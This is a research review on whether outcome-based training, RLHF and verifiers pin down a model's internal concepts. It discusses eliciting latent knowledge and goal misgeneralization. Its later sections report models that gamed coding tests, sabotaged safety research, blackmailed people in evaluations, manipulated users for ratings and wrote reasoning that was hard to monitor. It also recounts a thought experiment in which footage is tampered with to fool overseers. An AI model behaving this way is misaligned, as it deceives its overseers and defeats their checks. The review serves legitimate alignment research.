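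For two pretrained image classifiers, the average error was 0.38 of the largest distance after matching the order and signs of the coordinates, 0.31 after ICA, and 0.21 after the best rotation. ICA therefore achieved 40% of the improvement from the best rotation, which was fitted to both networks. For one pair of pretrained masked autoencoders, which fill in hidden parts of images, the error was 0.11 after the best rotation but 0.04 after the best linear map, so those two models evidently differed by more than a rotation.

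On four collections of images with known factors, applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder raised modularity, which measures whether each coordinate encodes only one factor, from 0.39 to 0.65. The best of three specialised methods scored 0.59. On photographs of a real robot arm, however, a specialised method scored 0.51 and the autoencoder with ICA scored 0.44. The researchers used the known factors to choose the training settings, so these scores show what the method can achieve when labels guide that choice.

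Their last experiment used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Technical differences between experiments also affect the images and can obscure the effects of editing a gene. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise edited cells and tested them on plates of cells not used in training. The table shows the results averaged over six genes. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random edited cell above a random unedited one, so guessing gives 0.5.

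| Representation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 |
| Rescaled to remove correlations | 0.72 |
| Rescaled, then rotated by ICA | 0.73 |
| Rescaled, then rotated at random | 0.70 |

The gain over a random rotation suggests that ICA found useful coordinates. As with the brain recordings, nobody knows the true factors, so the experiment can't show that the coordinates match them.

### Which solution does training choose?

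A penalty can turn any of these restrictions into a preference. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* tested one such penalty, on non-orthogonal derivative columns, by fitting 720 models to artificial data, half of them with the penalty. All the models fitted the data about equally well. Those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the true factors, even though these were available and fitted perfectly, while those with it often came close to perfect recovery. The true mixing functions all had orthogonal derivative columns, so the penalty favoured the right answer by design.

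Ordinary VAEs have a similar but unintended preference. Their encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate, which encourages the decoder to have orthogonal columns. When the same study replaced this noise with a more flexible kind and kept the rest of the model the same, the average score on a standard disentanglement measure fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on images of 3D shapes, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on flat shapes. The flexible version could match the assumed distribution of independent factors more closely, so the pressure towards independence does not explain the ordinary VAE's advantage.

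If neither the architecture nor the training favors particular coordinates, the initial weights can determine what each coordinate represents. Suppose an autoencoder's representation lies between two linear layers, with weights W before it and V after it. For any rotation Q, replacing W with QW and V with VQᵀ rotates the representation and leaves the output unchanged. The gradients rotate in the same way, so plain gradient descent from the rotated weights ends at a rotated copy of the original solution. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance, both starting points are equally likely, so the random seed determines which mixture of factors each coordinate holds.

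Two runs that start from the same weights can agree coordinate by coordinate because of that shared start, even if no coordinate corresponds to a factor in the world. Optimisers that scale the step for each weight separately, such as Adam, favour some directions, but there is no reason for those directions to match concepts such as pedestrians or red lights. The wider networks that Nielsen and colleagues trained agreed more with each other, but this does not show that they agreed on the right concepts.

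### Is the intended concept the simplest?

If training favours simple solutions, it will favour the intended concepts only if they are the simplest, which depends on how we measure simplicity. Suppose we measure it by how much information the concepts carry. If pedestrians and red lights are independent and each appears in half the scenes, the two intended concepts carry 2 bits. A single concept for "pedestrian or red light" carries only 0.81 bits and still gives every correct label.

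This holds whenever a rule computes the label from the concepts. The concepts must carry at least as much information as the label, and they carry exactly as much only if the label determines them. A bias toward less information therefore favours concepts that restate the label. The models that recorded only whether digits were odd or even, instead of which digits they were, fit this pattern.

We could instead measure simplicity by the length of the program that computes the concepts. A detector for "pedestrian or red light" has to recognise both things anyway, so keeping them separate may add little to the program. But program length depends on which basic operations are available. A network that started with detectors for "pedestrian" and "red light" would have to compute "exactly one of the two" as their XOR, while one that started with "exactly one of the two" and "red light" would have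 to compute "pedestrian" as the XOR of those, so neither pair is simpler in itself. A convolutional network might favour "pedestrian" because a pedestrian occupies one patch of the image, but that preference would come from the architecture and the world, and we could not infer it from the stop-or-go labels.

Gradient descent also does not reliably find the tidiest network, as Kumar and colleagues' copies of the Picbreeder images showed.

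A bias thus helps only if it favours the concepts people want, and the theorems assume this match. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* illustrates the choice with a ball on a field. We can describe the ball's position by two distances along the sides of the field, or by its distance and direction from a fixed point, and both descriptions have orthogonal columns. The theorem selects the description whose values can occur in every combination. On a rectangular field, that is the pair of distances, and on a fan-shaped baseball outfield, it is the distance and direction from home plate. A coach might want either description on either field, and we could not tell which from any recording of the ball's positions.

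## Does rewarding only outcomes leave an AI system's concepts open?

The theorems so far concern observations and labels, but developers also train language models by rewarding their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In mathematics and coding, a verifier that accepts or rejects the final answer can replace the reward model. Published results establish what this training determines about scores and behaviour, but we mostly have to infer from the theorems on labels what it determines about internal concepts.

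### What comparisons fix

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for a prompt x as

exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Here r is the score, and only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 2 and 1 predict that the first answer wins 73% of the time, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and show that equivalent functions predict the same preferences. If the comparisons link all the answers to a prompt, functions that predict the same preferences must also be equivalent, because the log odds of each choice equal the difference in scores. This ambiguity doesn't affect the choice among answers to one prompt.

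More flexible reward models leave more undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer a standard deviation as well as a mean score, so comparisons no longer determine the scale either. The paper fixes both the mean and the standard deviation by adding the probability that an answer's value exceeds each of two thresholds. If an answer exceeds 0 with probability 84% and 1 with probability 50%, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1.

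Preference comparisons do not determine the features a reward model uses to compute its score. A typical reward model is a language model with a final linear layer that outputs one number, so r(x, y) = w·h(x, y), where h is the last-layer representation. The log odds of a preference are then w·(h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂)). We can infer from the softmax theorem that comparisons constrain h only along the direction w, just as a stop-or-go label fixes one direction of a driving network's representation. If h has 4,096 dimensions, comparisons leave the other 4,095 unconstrained. Suppose raters value accuracy and politeness equally. One reward model could represent the two separately and add them, while another could represent only their sum, and both would predict the same preferences for every pair of responses.

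*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a reward model must give the same score to any answers that its features merge, so fitting comparisons requires different features for answers that should get different scores. But the paper also shows that no set of scores may fit the comparisons perfectly. Suppose three raters rank three answers as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two-thirds of them prefer answer 1 to 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. Matching each preference requires a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69, but the three differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the model doesn't need to distinguish them.

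### Training with and without a penalty

The next stage trains a policy, which assigns a probability to every answer to a prompt. If a verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training maximises only the average reward, every policy that always gives right answers is optimal. Such policies can differ in how often they give each right answer, so the reward does not determine their output probabilities, and the softmax theorem does not apply.

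Developers often add a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues restate the known solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other policy does as well, we can rewrite the average reward minus the penalty as β log Z(x) − β·KL(π, π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy π, and the divergence is zero only if π equals π\*. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes Z(x) but not the policy.

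For example, suppose the right answer to a question is one half and the verifier accepts both "1/2" and "0.5". With β = 0.5, the factor for each accepted answer is exp(2), or about 7.4.

| Answer | Starting policy | An optimum without a penalty | Another optimum without a penalty | The only optimum with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (accepted) | 60% | 100% | 0% | 72.5% |
| 1/2 (accepted) | 20% | 0% | 100% | 24.2% |
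| 0.4 (rejected) | 20% | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |

The rest of the argument is an inference. If two training runs both reach the optimum exactly, each answer has the same probability in both models, and therefore so does each next token after every partial answer. If the models' label weights also satisfy the diversity condition, the softmax theorem implies that an invertible linear map relates their last layers on the training prompts.

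The table also shows that this extra agreement comes from the starting model. The penalised policy is still three times as likely to answer "0.5" as "1/2", as the starting policy was, because the verifier scores them equally. The reward changes only the odds between accepted and rejected answers, so the odds within each group stay as they were in the starting model.

Real training runs satisfy these assumptions only approximately. They stop before reaching the optimum, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that models with nearly equal outputs can have dissimilar representations. The inference also does not cover earlier layers or prompts outside the training set.

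### Concepts that coincide on every prompt

Neither data filtered by human raters nor comparisons between answers can separate "honest" from "convincing to raters". If "true" and "raters would judge this true" coincide for every answer in training, a model can earn the same reward by relying on either one. A larger KL penalty would not help, because it also depends only on outputs for the training prompts.

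*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies identifiability theory to this problem. It treats each rater as a separate task that depends on only a few factors, much like the sparse tasks of Lachapelle and colleagues. If one rater relies on factors 1 to 4 and another on factors 3 to 5, they share factors 3 and 4. The paper's theorem shows that the shared factors can be recovered as a group, up to an invertible map, if the raters are sufficiently varied and their scores are weighted sums of the factors. The recovered group excludes a preference that only one rater has, such as a preference for long answers.

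Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading factor that every rater uses is indistinguishable from a genuine one. So if a confident tone sways every rater, adding raters of the same kind does not help. If developers can measure the source of the bias, such as length, another theorem in the paper shows that the wanted factors can be separated from those that vary with it, and as few as two values of the measured attribute can be enough. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves a similar result for data from several environments that differ only in the misleading factors.

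### The vault and the diamond

It is harder to measure a bias if it consists of whatever people fail to notice. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study this case through a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system works in three steps:

1. A predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
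2. Another model, trained on human judgements, rates how good the predicted footage looks.
3. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one with a high rating.

Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. The footage would look perfect, so the system would not rule out this plan. But the predictor must have taken the tampering into account to predict the footage.

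The developers therefore add a reporter, an extra set of output layers that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator finds the predictor's variables for the diamond's location and puts them into words. A human simulator computes what a person who saw the footage and the actions would believe, and reports that.

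| Scene | In training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it after obvious tampering | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it after tampering that no person could detect | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so their losses are equal. If the people labelling the scenes make mistakes, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes. This predictor has the right concept, which a network with a reasoning shortcut may lack, but it is still an open question which of the predictor's variables the reporter uses.

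*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a condition that removes this kind of ambiguity. In its linear model, human feedback on the cases people understand also determines the remaining cases if the understood cases vary in enough directions. The condition fails if the predictor represents both "the diamond is in the room" and "a person would believe the diamond is in the room", because the two are either both true or both false in every scene that people understand correctly. To separate them, developers would need scenes that fool the observers but whose true state the developers know by other means.

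### Attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues looked for such scenes and for penalties that would favour the direct translator. For each proposal, they then tried to construct a case where it fails.

| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A person tampers with the vault in ways that fool other people, then labels the scene | The reporter could simulate a better observer, one who checks for every trick a person might think of |
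| AI assistants first improve people's understanding of the world | Gradient descent may learn facts that assisted science could discover only at a much higher cost |
| Penalise complex reporters | The translator may become more complex as the predictor grows, while a human simulator does not |
| Penalise slow reporters | Translation may also become slower as the predictor grows, while simulating a person may stay fairly cheap |
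| Penalise reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether the theft will happen |
| Penalise answers that are inconsistent across related scenes | The reporter could learn to give answers that merely look consistent |

These worst cases are meant to show that a proposal could fail, not that it probably would. Some are weaker than others. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a set of training questions hard enough that translation would take less computation than simulation, and they thought several of the penalties were worth pursuing. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

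The more recent *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a language model during training how good its evaluator is, then asking it in deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. But if the training evaluators all share a blind spot, their feedback doesn't determine whether "ideal" means an evaluator without that blind spot.

### The older problem of finding the diamond

A direct translator needs a dictionary between the model's variables and human concepts, and finding one is called ontology identification. An older version of the problem is how to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Suppose the program models the world as atoms, with a special symbol for carbon. Its programmers can define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. If the program later learns nuclear physics and switches to a model of protons, neutrons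 and electrons, the symbol for carbon is gone and the definition no longer refers to anything. People would naturally redefine carbon as a nucleus with six protons, but nobody had a general rule for making such changes.

Christiano and colleagues pose the same problem for a trained model. A person might track whether the diamond is in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country, while the model records what is at each point in space. Translating between the two is then fairly simple, because it only requires searching those points for the diamond. They worry more about messy differences, where the model's variables are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones and no short explanation connects the two.

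Identifiability theorems solve only part of this problem. The softmax theorem and the theorem on natural latents relate one model's variables to another's, but neither determines which function of those variables means "diamond". An engineer with labels for enough scenes could estimate that function, but in the vault example the missing labels are the ones that would distinguish the two reporters.

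### What the impossibility theorem proves

The problem can arise even if people and models use the same variables. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) assumes that they do, and represents training as a causal graph in which an evaluator rewards the answer it considers most likely. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most likely itself, while an evaluation simulator, the paper's version of the human simulator, gives the evaluator's best guess.

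They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. In one of their examples, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect and is always right on the training examples. An agent can learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say, and these differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

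The second theorem applies to training strategies that do not distinguish between agents that perform equally well. It does not cover a strategy that also examines the agent's internal computation, or whose inductive bias favours honesty. The paper also shows that, in suitable environments, an agent that is capable enough and has enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true. Correct feedback can therefore encourage honesty where the evaluator is reliable, but it does not guarantee honesty elsewhere.

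### Scoring the steps instead

In *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for supervising the process. One of their examples is MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. It has one network to represent the state of the game, another to predict how the state changes and a third to evaluate it. The system trains all three together to maximise reward and to be consistent with one another, so the "state" doesn't have to describe the board in any way a person would recognise, even though the parts look meaningful.

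In a process-based system, each part has a job that people understand and is trained on how well it does that job. For instance, to find out whether iron supplements help, one part could search for studies, another could check whether each was a randomised trial, and a third could summarise those that pass. Stuhlmüller and Byun give two main reasons to prefer process-based systems. These systems can work on questions whose outcomes take decades to observe, such as the effects of a policy, and they give a model no outcome measure to game. Stuhlmüller and Byun also admit that competition favours training on outcomes. Engineers can nearly always improve a given metric by training all the parts together, which soon changes what each part means. End-to-end systems have already replaced more structured ones in vision and language processing.

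Process-based systems also may not stay easier to understand as they grow. A program with thousands of hand-written parts can fail in unexpected ways, and the time spent checking each part might be better used to specify the outcome.

Scoring a step adds a label for that step. For the driving network, labels for both "pedestrian" and "red light" reduce the 27 possible remappings to one, because the network has to compute its decision from those two values. A language model's answer may not depend on its written reasoning in this way. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) notes that we cannot verify that a chain of reasoning was causally necessary for the final answer. A model could therefore write steps that score perfectly but compute its answer some other way. Even if the model does use the steps, scoring them checks only the text, and "the diamond is in the room" could still mean that people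 would think the diamond is there.

### When outcomes are enough

For learning a good policy, outcomes can be nearly as informative as step scores. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare two kinds of data about tasks with H steps. Process data give the reward for every step, while outcome data give only the total. Their method fits a reward function for single steps to the totals by least squares, then uses it to fill in the missing step rewards. For any policy, the error in its predicted average total is at most proportional to

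H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted probability of failure. C measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the policy takes an action in a state to how often that action appears in that state in the data.

C concerns single steps rather than whole sequences. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions each, and the data come from random choices. The sequence that takes the better action at every step appears about once in a million random attempts. But if the state records only the step number, the better action at any given step appears in half the attempts, so C is 2. Jia and colleagues point out that this advantage largely disappears when a language model's actions are single tokens, because the state is then the whole text so far, and covering the last state means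 covering the entire sequence.

The theorem concerns average reward, which can stay the same even when the rewards for individual steps change. If every attempt has two steps, adding 5 to the reward for the first and subtracting 5 from the reward for the second leaves every total the same. Both reward functions fit the outcome data equally well, but the difference between them doesn't matter for choosing a policy. The model's internal variables don't appear in the theorem, so two networks with very different concepts could both meet its guarantee.

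Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantages of any reference policy can serve as step rewards, which makes the difference between good steps and meaningful steps especially clear. The advantage of an action is how much it raises the expected total compared with the reference policy's average action. A new policy's expected total exceeds the reference policy's by exactly the expected sum of the advantages it collects, so maximising that sum also maximises the expected total.

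Suppose a model has a 50% chance of reaching the right answer, and its next line raises this to 80%. The line's advantage is 0.3, whether it is a valid deduction or a lucky guess from a hint in the question. Step rewards computed this way come entirely from outcomes, so they measure whether a step helps the model reach the right answer, not whether the step is true. Using them to automate process supervision may produce better policies, but it adds no information about what the steps mean.

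### Does pretraining already settle the concepts?

Before reward training starts, a language model has already learned to predict text, which is a much richer outcome than a single score. The label at each position in the text has tens of thousands of possible values, and predicting these labels well requires knowledge of chemistry, geography, grammar and many other subjects. The KL penalty then keeps the trained policy close to this starting point. The objection that a yes-or-no reward fixes only one direction therefore applies to what the reward adds, not to everything the model knows.

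This reply makes it plausible that a language model has separate concepts for "true" and "people would say this is true", since text contains many cases where the two differ, such as reports of past errors. But it does not show which concept a reward for good answers will strengthen. Training a model to predict text also rewards modeling what people would write. Christiano and colleagues observe that it may become increasingly unclear whether large language models use words to explain their own beliefs or only to predict what a person would say.

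Others expect the structure of the world to constrain a network's concepts more. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) suggests that networks succeed because the world contains algorithmic patterns for them to learn, and that their internal structures may reflect those patterns. If so, different networks may share many concepts, as the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts.

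However, their main argument is about how networks can differ. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data, compute their answers in different ways, and therefore behave differently on new inputs. To explain which solution learning favours, they use singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks. Let u be a simple solution and v a complex one. With n training examples, the log odds of u against v are approximately

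(ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) · n + (λ(v) − λ(u)) · log n

where ℓ is a solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose the complex solution is the intended one and has a loss that is lower by 0.01, while the simple solution's complexity is lower by 10. The formula then favours the simple, wrong solution until there are about 9,100 examples, after which the intended one takes over.

If the two solutions fit equally well, as the two reporters do, the first term is zero. We can infer that more data of the same kind would only strengthen the preference for the simpler solution. Shared structure in the world would help if it made direct translation simpler than simulating a person, but Christiano and colleagues argue that either could be simpler. The formula describes Bayesian inference, which gradient descent need not follow, though Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments on small models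 where the two behaved similarly.

### Does safe behaviour need human concepts?

This ambiguity may not matter if the system behaves well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this idea precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They call an ambiguity harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that use. They show that many kinds of data, including the choices of an expert who sometimes makes mistakes, leave the reward function ambiguous but still determine the best policy, provided the environment stays the same. Finding that policy then doesn't require knowing which reward function is the true one. Similarly, a driving network that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" is safe under the rule it was trained on.

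The reply is much weaker once the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both rooms averages 1, and so does a reward of 3 in A and −1 in B, so an expert would behave the same way under either. Now suppose a locked door sends the agent to B 90% of the time. The first reward still averages 1, but the second now averages −0.6, and the agent may start to avoid the action. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a data source can't distinguish between such rewards, the average learned reward for an action can take any value wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones. The theorem holds only for rewards that vary with where an action leads. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that even in a fixed environment, an expert's choices don't determine the reward in situations the expert never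 reaches.

Developers could also limit systems to tasks that people can check. Christiano and colleagues describe this as one of optimists' two main hopes, the other being that honest answers will generalise easily. They argue that reliable answers to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, may be enough for safety, and they do not think a system must share every human concept.

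## What have experiments on outcome-trained models found?

In the vault example, two reporters give the same answers in training and different ones afterwards. Researchers can build such cases on purpose by training a model on data where two goals or concepts coincide, then separating the two at test time to see which one the model's behaviour follows. Other experiments keep the rewarded answers the same and measure something the reward doesn't depend on, such as whether the written reasoning is correct.

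### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was at the right end of every training level, so getting the coin and going to the right end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles competently, so it had kept its skills but appeared to pursue the wrong goal.

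An agent that ignores the coin will often hit it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that moved right at random. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to find coins anywhere. We would expect this if the problem was that the original levels rewarded two goals equally, since the new levels reward only one of them. But equal rewards were not the whole problem in a similar maze game, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The agent kept using the top right corner as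 a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region, even though using the corner lost it some reward when the region was smaller.

The behaviour also fits more than one wrong goal, since the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. When Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall, it kept going in all 114 trials. However, the agent's critic, the component that predicts future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and its predictions hardly changed when a coin was visible. A single reward had thus produced two different substitutes for the coin in one agent. Neither test rules out that the network had a concept of a coin, because it could have detected coins without using them to choose its moves.

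In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward did not specify whether the goal was lines or yellow things, so we can call this a mistake only if we know that the trainers wanted lines.

### Right answers from wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared outcome and process supervision on school maths problems, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. For outcome supervision, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right final answer. For process supervision, it learned to imitate complete human solutions. Raters then looked for mistakes in solutions whose final answers were right.

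The last three rows of the table add a reward model that picks the best of many solutions. It learned to predict from each step whether the final answer would be right, so it also needed only outcome labels.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process: human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome, with a reward model to pick solutions | 16.6% | 12.4% |
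| Outcome, with a reward model in training as well | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Process, with a reward model to pick solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |

In the first two rows, the final answers are about equally good, but the outcome-trained model made more mistakes in its reasoning. For example, it correctly worked out that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The rates are 7.9% for the outcome-trained model and 4.8% for the process-trained model if we count only mistakes that both raters found, and 31.7% and 18.0% if we count mistakes that either rater found. The process-trained model was also trained on hundreds of tokens of human text per problem, so its advantage may come partly from imitating good writing.

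The fourth row shows that outcome labels can teach a model a lot about which steps are correct. The reward model's judgements agreed with human labels for the steps 85% of the time, but agreed only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that spotting a wrong step is easier than working out the answer. In maths, a wrong step also rarely leads to a right answer, so the outcome carries information about the steps. They warn that this may not be true in other domains. For instance, an assistant that manipulates its users may get better ratings.

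Correct steps are useful for checking an answer only if the model relies on them. To test whether a model does, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model with outcome rewards on 40 reasoning tasks. They cut off its reasoning at different points and made it answer immediately. If the model is just as confident of its final answer wherever they cut, the rest of the reasoning made no difference. By this measure, the reasoning became less important during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. They also tested whether a second model gave the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. Agreement fell on 17 tasks.

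Many of these tasks may not need written reasoning. On tasks where both scores ended near zero, a model trained to answer directly did slightly better than one trained to reason first. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. But Yu and colleagues could also change how much the model relied on its reasoning, without changing its accuracy, by adding a reward for either score. The outcome reward alone therefore did not determine how much the model relied on its reasoning. Training first on a few dozen worked solutions from a stronger model also raised both scores.

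### Do the words keep their meaning?

Even if a model relies on its written reasoning, the words may not mean what they seem to. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied how far outcome rewards let a model's language drift from ordinary usage. One of their models wrote about the cost of a dog when calculating the cost of grooming it.

They define drift as the KL divergence between the solutions people would write, including the answers, and those the model writes. They prove that supervised training on a fixed set of solutions limits drift, because the loss rises if the model gives those solutions a very low probability. Outcome rewards set no limit because they don't score the reasoning. This shows that unlimited drift is possible, but not that it is likely.

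Their third theorem is that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn. They think this suggests that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance, but the proof doesn't establish that. Suppose people answer 12 to a question 90% of the time and something else 10% of the time. The highest-scoring model always answers 12. As a model's probability of giving any other answer approaches zero, its divergence from the human distribution grows without limit, even if every word of its reasoning is ordinary. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the wording need not change, but reply that if people usually get a problem wrong, a model that followed people's reasoning and still gave the right answer would have to be using the words differently.

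Researchers trained three small models on school maths problems, either with outcome rewards or on human solutions, and repeated each run with five random seeds. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed which answer the trained model had given. In the table, a negative difference means the outcome-trained models were harder to follow than those trained on human solutions.

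| Model | Accuracy, outcome rewards | Accuracy, human solutions | Difference for outside readers | Difference for runs with other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The text written by the outcome-trained Llama and Gemma models was harder to follow, even for models trained the same way from a different seed. Each run seems to have changed the model's writing in a different way. This resembles a failure of statistical identifiability, but it concerns written text, not internal variables.

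Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller therefore propose that drift occurs when a task requires new behaviour. Three models and one set of problems are weak evidence for this, since Qwen may differ from the others in many ways. Reasoning can also be hard to follow because it is muddled or skips steps, even when its words keep their usual meanings. Low accuracy alone doesn't explain the gaps, which were about as large when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy.

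Larger models sometimes write reasoning that people cannot read. According to Sullivan and Koller, Arun Jose found in 2025 that removing such passages considerably reduced the performance of frontier models. The passages evidently help, perhaps because the words have acquired private meanings or because writing more text lets the model do more computation.

### The same answers under a different instruction

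An outcome reward doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so the reasoning can vary. In experiments on inoculation prompting, by contrast, researchers keep the entire response the same and change only the instruction before it. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then also used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for the test, the model replied in English but still often used capitals.

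The instruction is part of the input, so the two training sets differ slightly. When the instruction is present, a model can fit the data either by always speaking Spanish or by speaking Spanish only when told to. These two rules produce different outputs only when the prompt lacks the instruction, just as the two goals in CoinRun produce different behavior only when the coin is moved.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on data where a wrong concept predicts the label. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned the ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. They tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the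 misleading pattern. Naming an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, helped much less.

Both papers suggest that an instruction works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues tested, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training were better at preventing it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions produced the behaviour beforehand, yet they still worked. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that such instructions often fail to produce the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. Small changes in wording can matter too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers much more than "Respond as if the above solution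 is correct" did.

### When cheating spreads

Inoculation prompting can also reduce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code may start to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues reduced this effect by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. After training, the model still wrote insecure code without the instruction.

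These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but the same thing can happen with outcome rewards. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that learned to cheat in coding tasks during reinforcement learning, for instance by passing tests without solving the problem. The models also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, as *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts. When a prompt during training described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

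Jose and Stastny replicated this with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that it could pass only by cheating, and trained it five times under each condition. Without a prompt permitting cheating, the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on tests such as whether they would blackmail someone or frame a colleague. With the prompt, the models also cheated, but they scored about the same as models that had never learned to. The same reward therefore had different effects on misalignment, although the rewarded text was not identical in the two conditions, because in reinforcement learning each model trains on its own answers.

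The result depends on the setting. Jose and Stastny used only one model and one set of tasks, and a replication by Satvik Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from these prompts.

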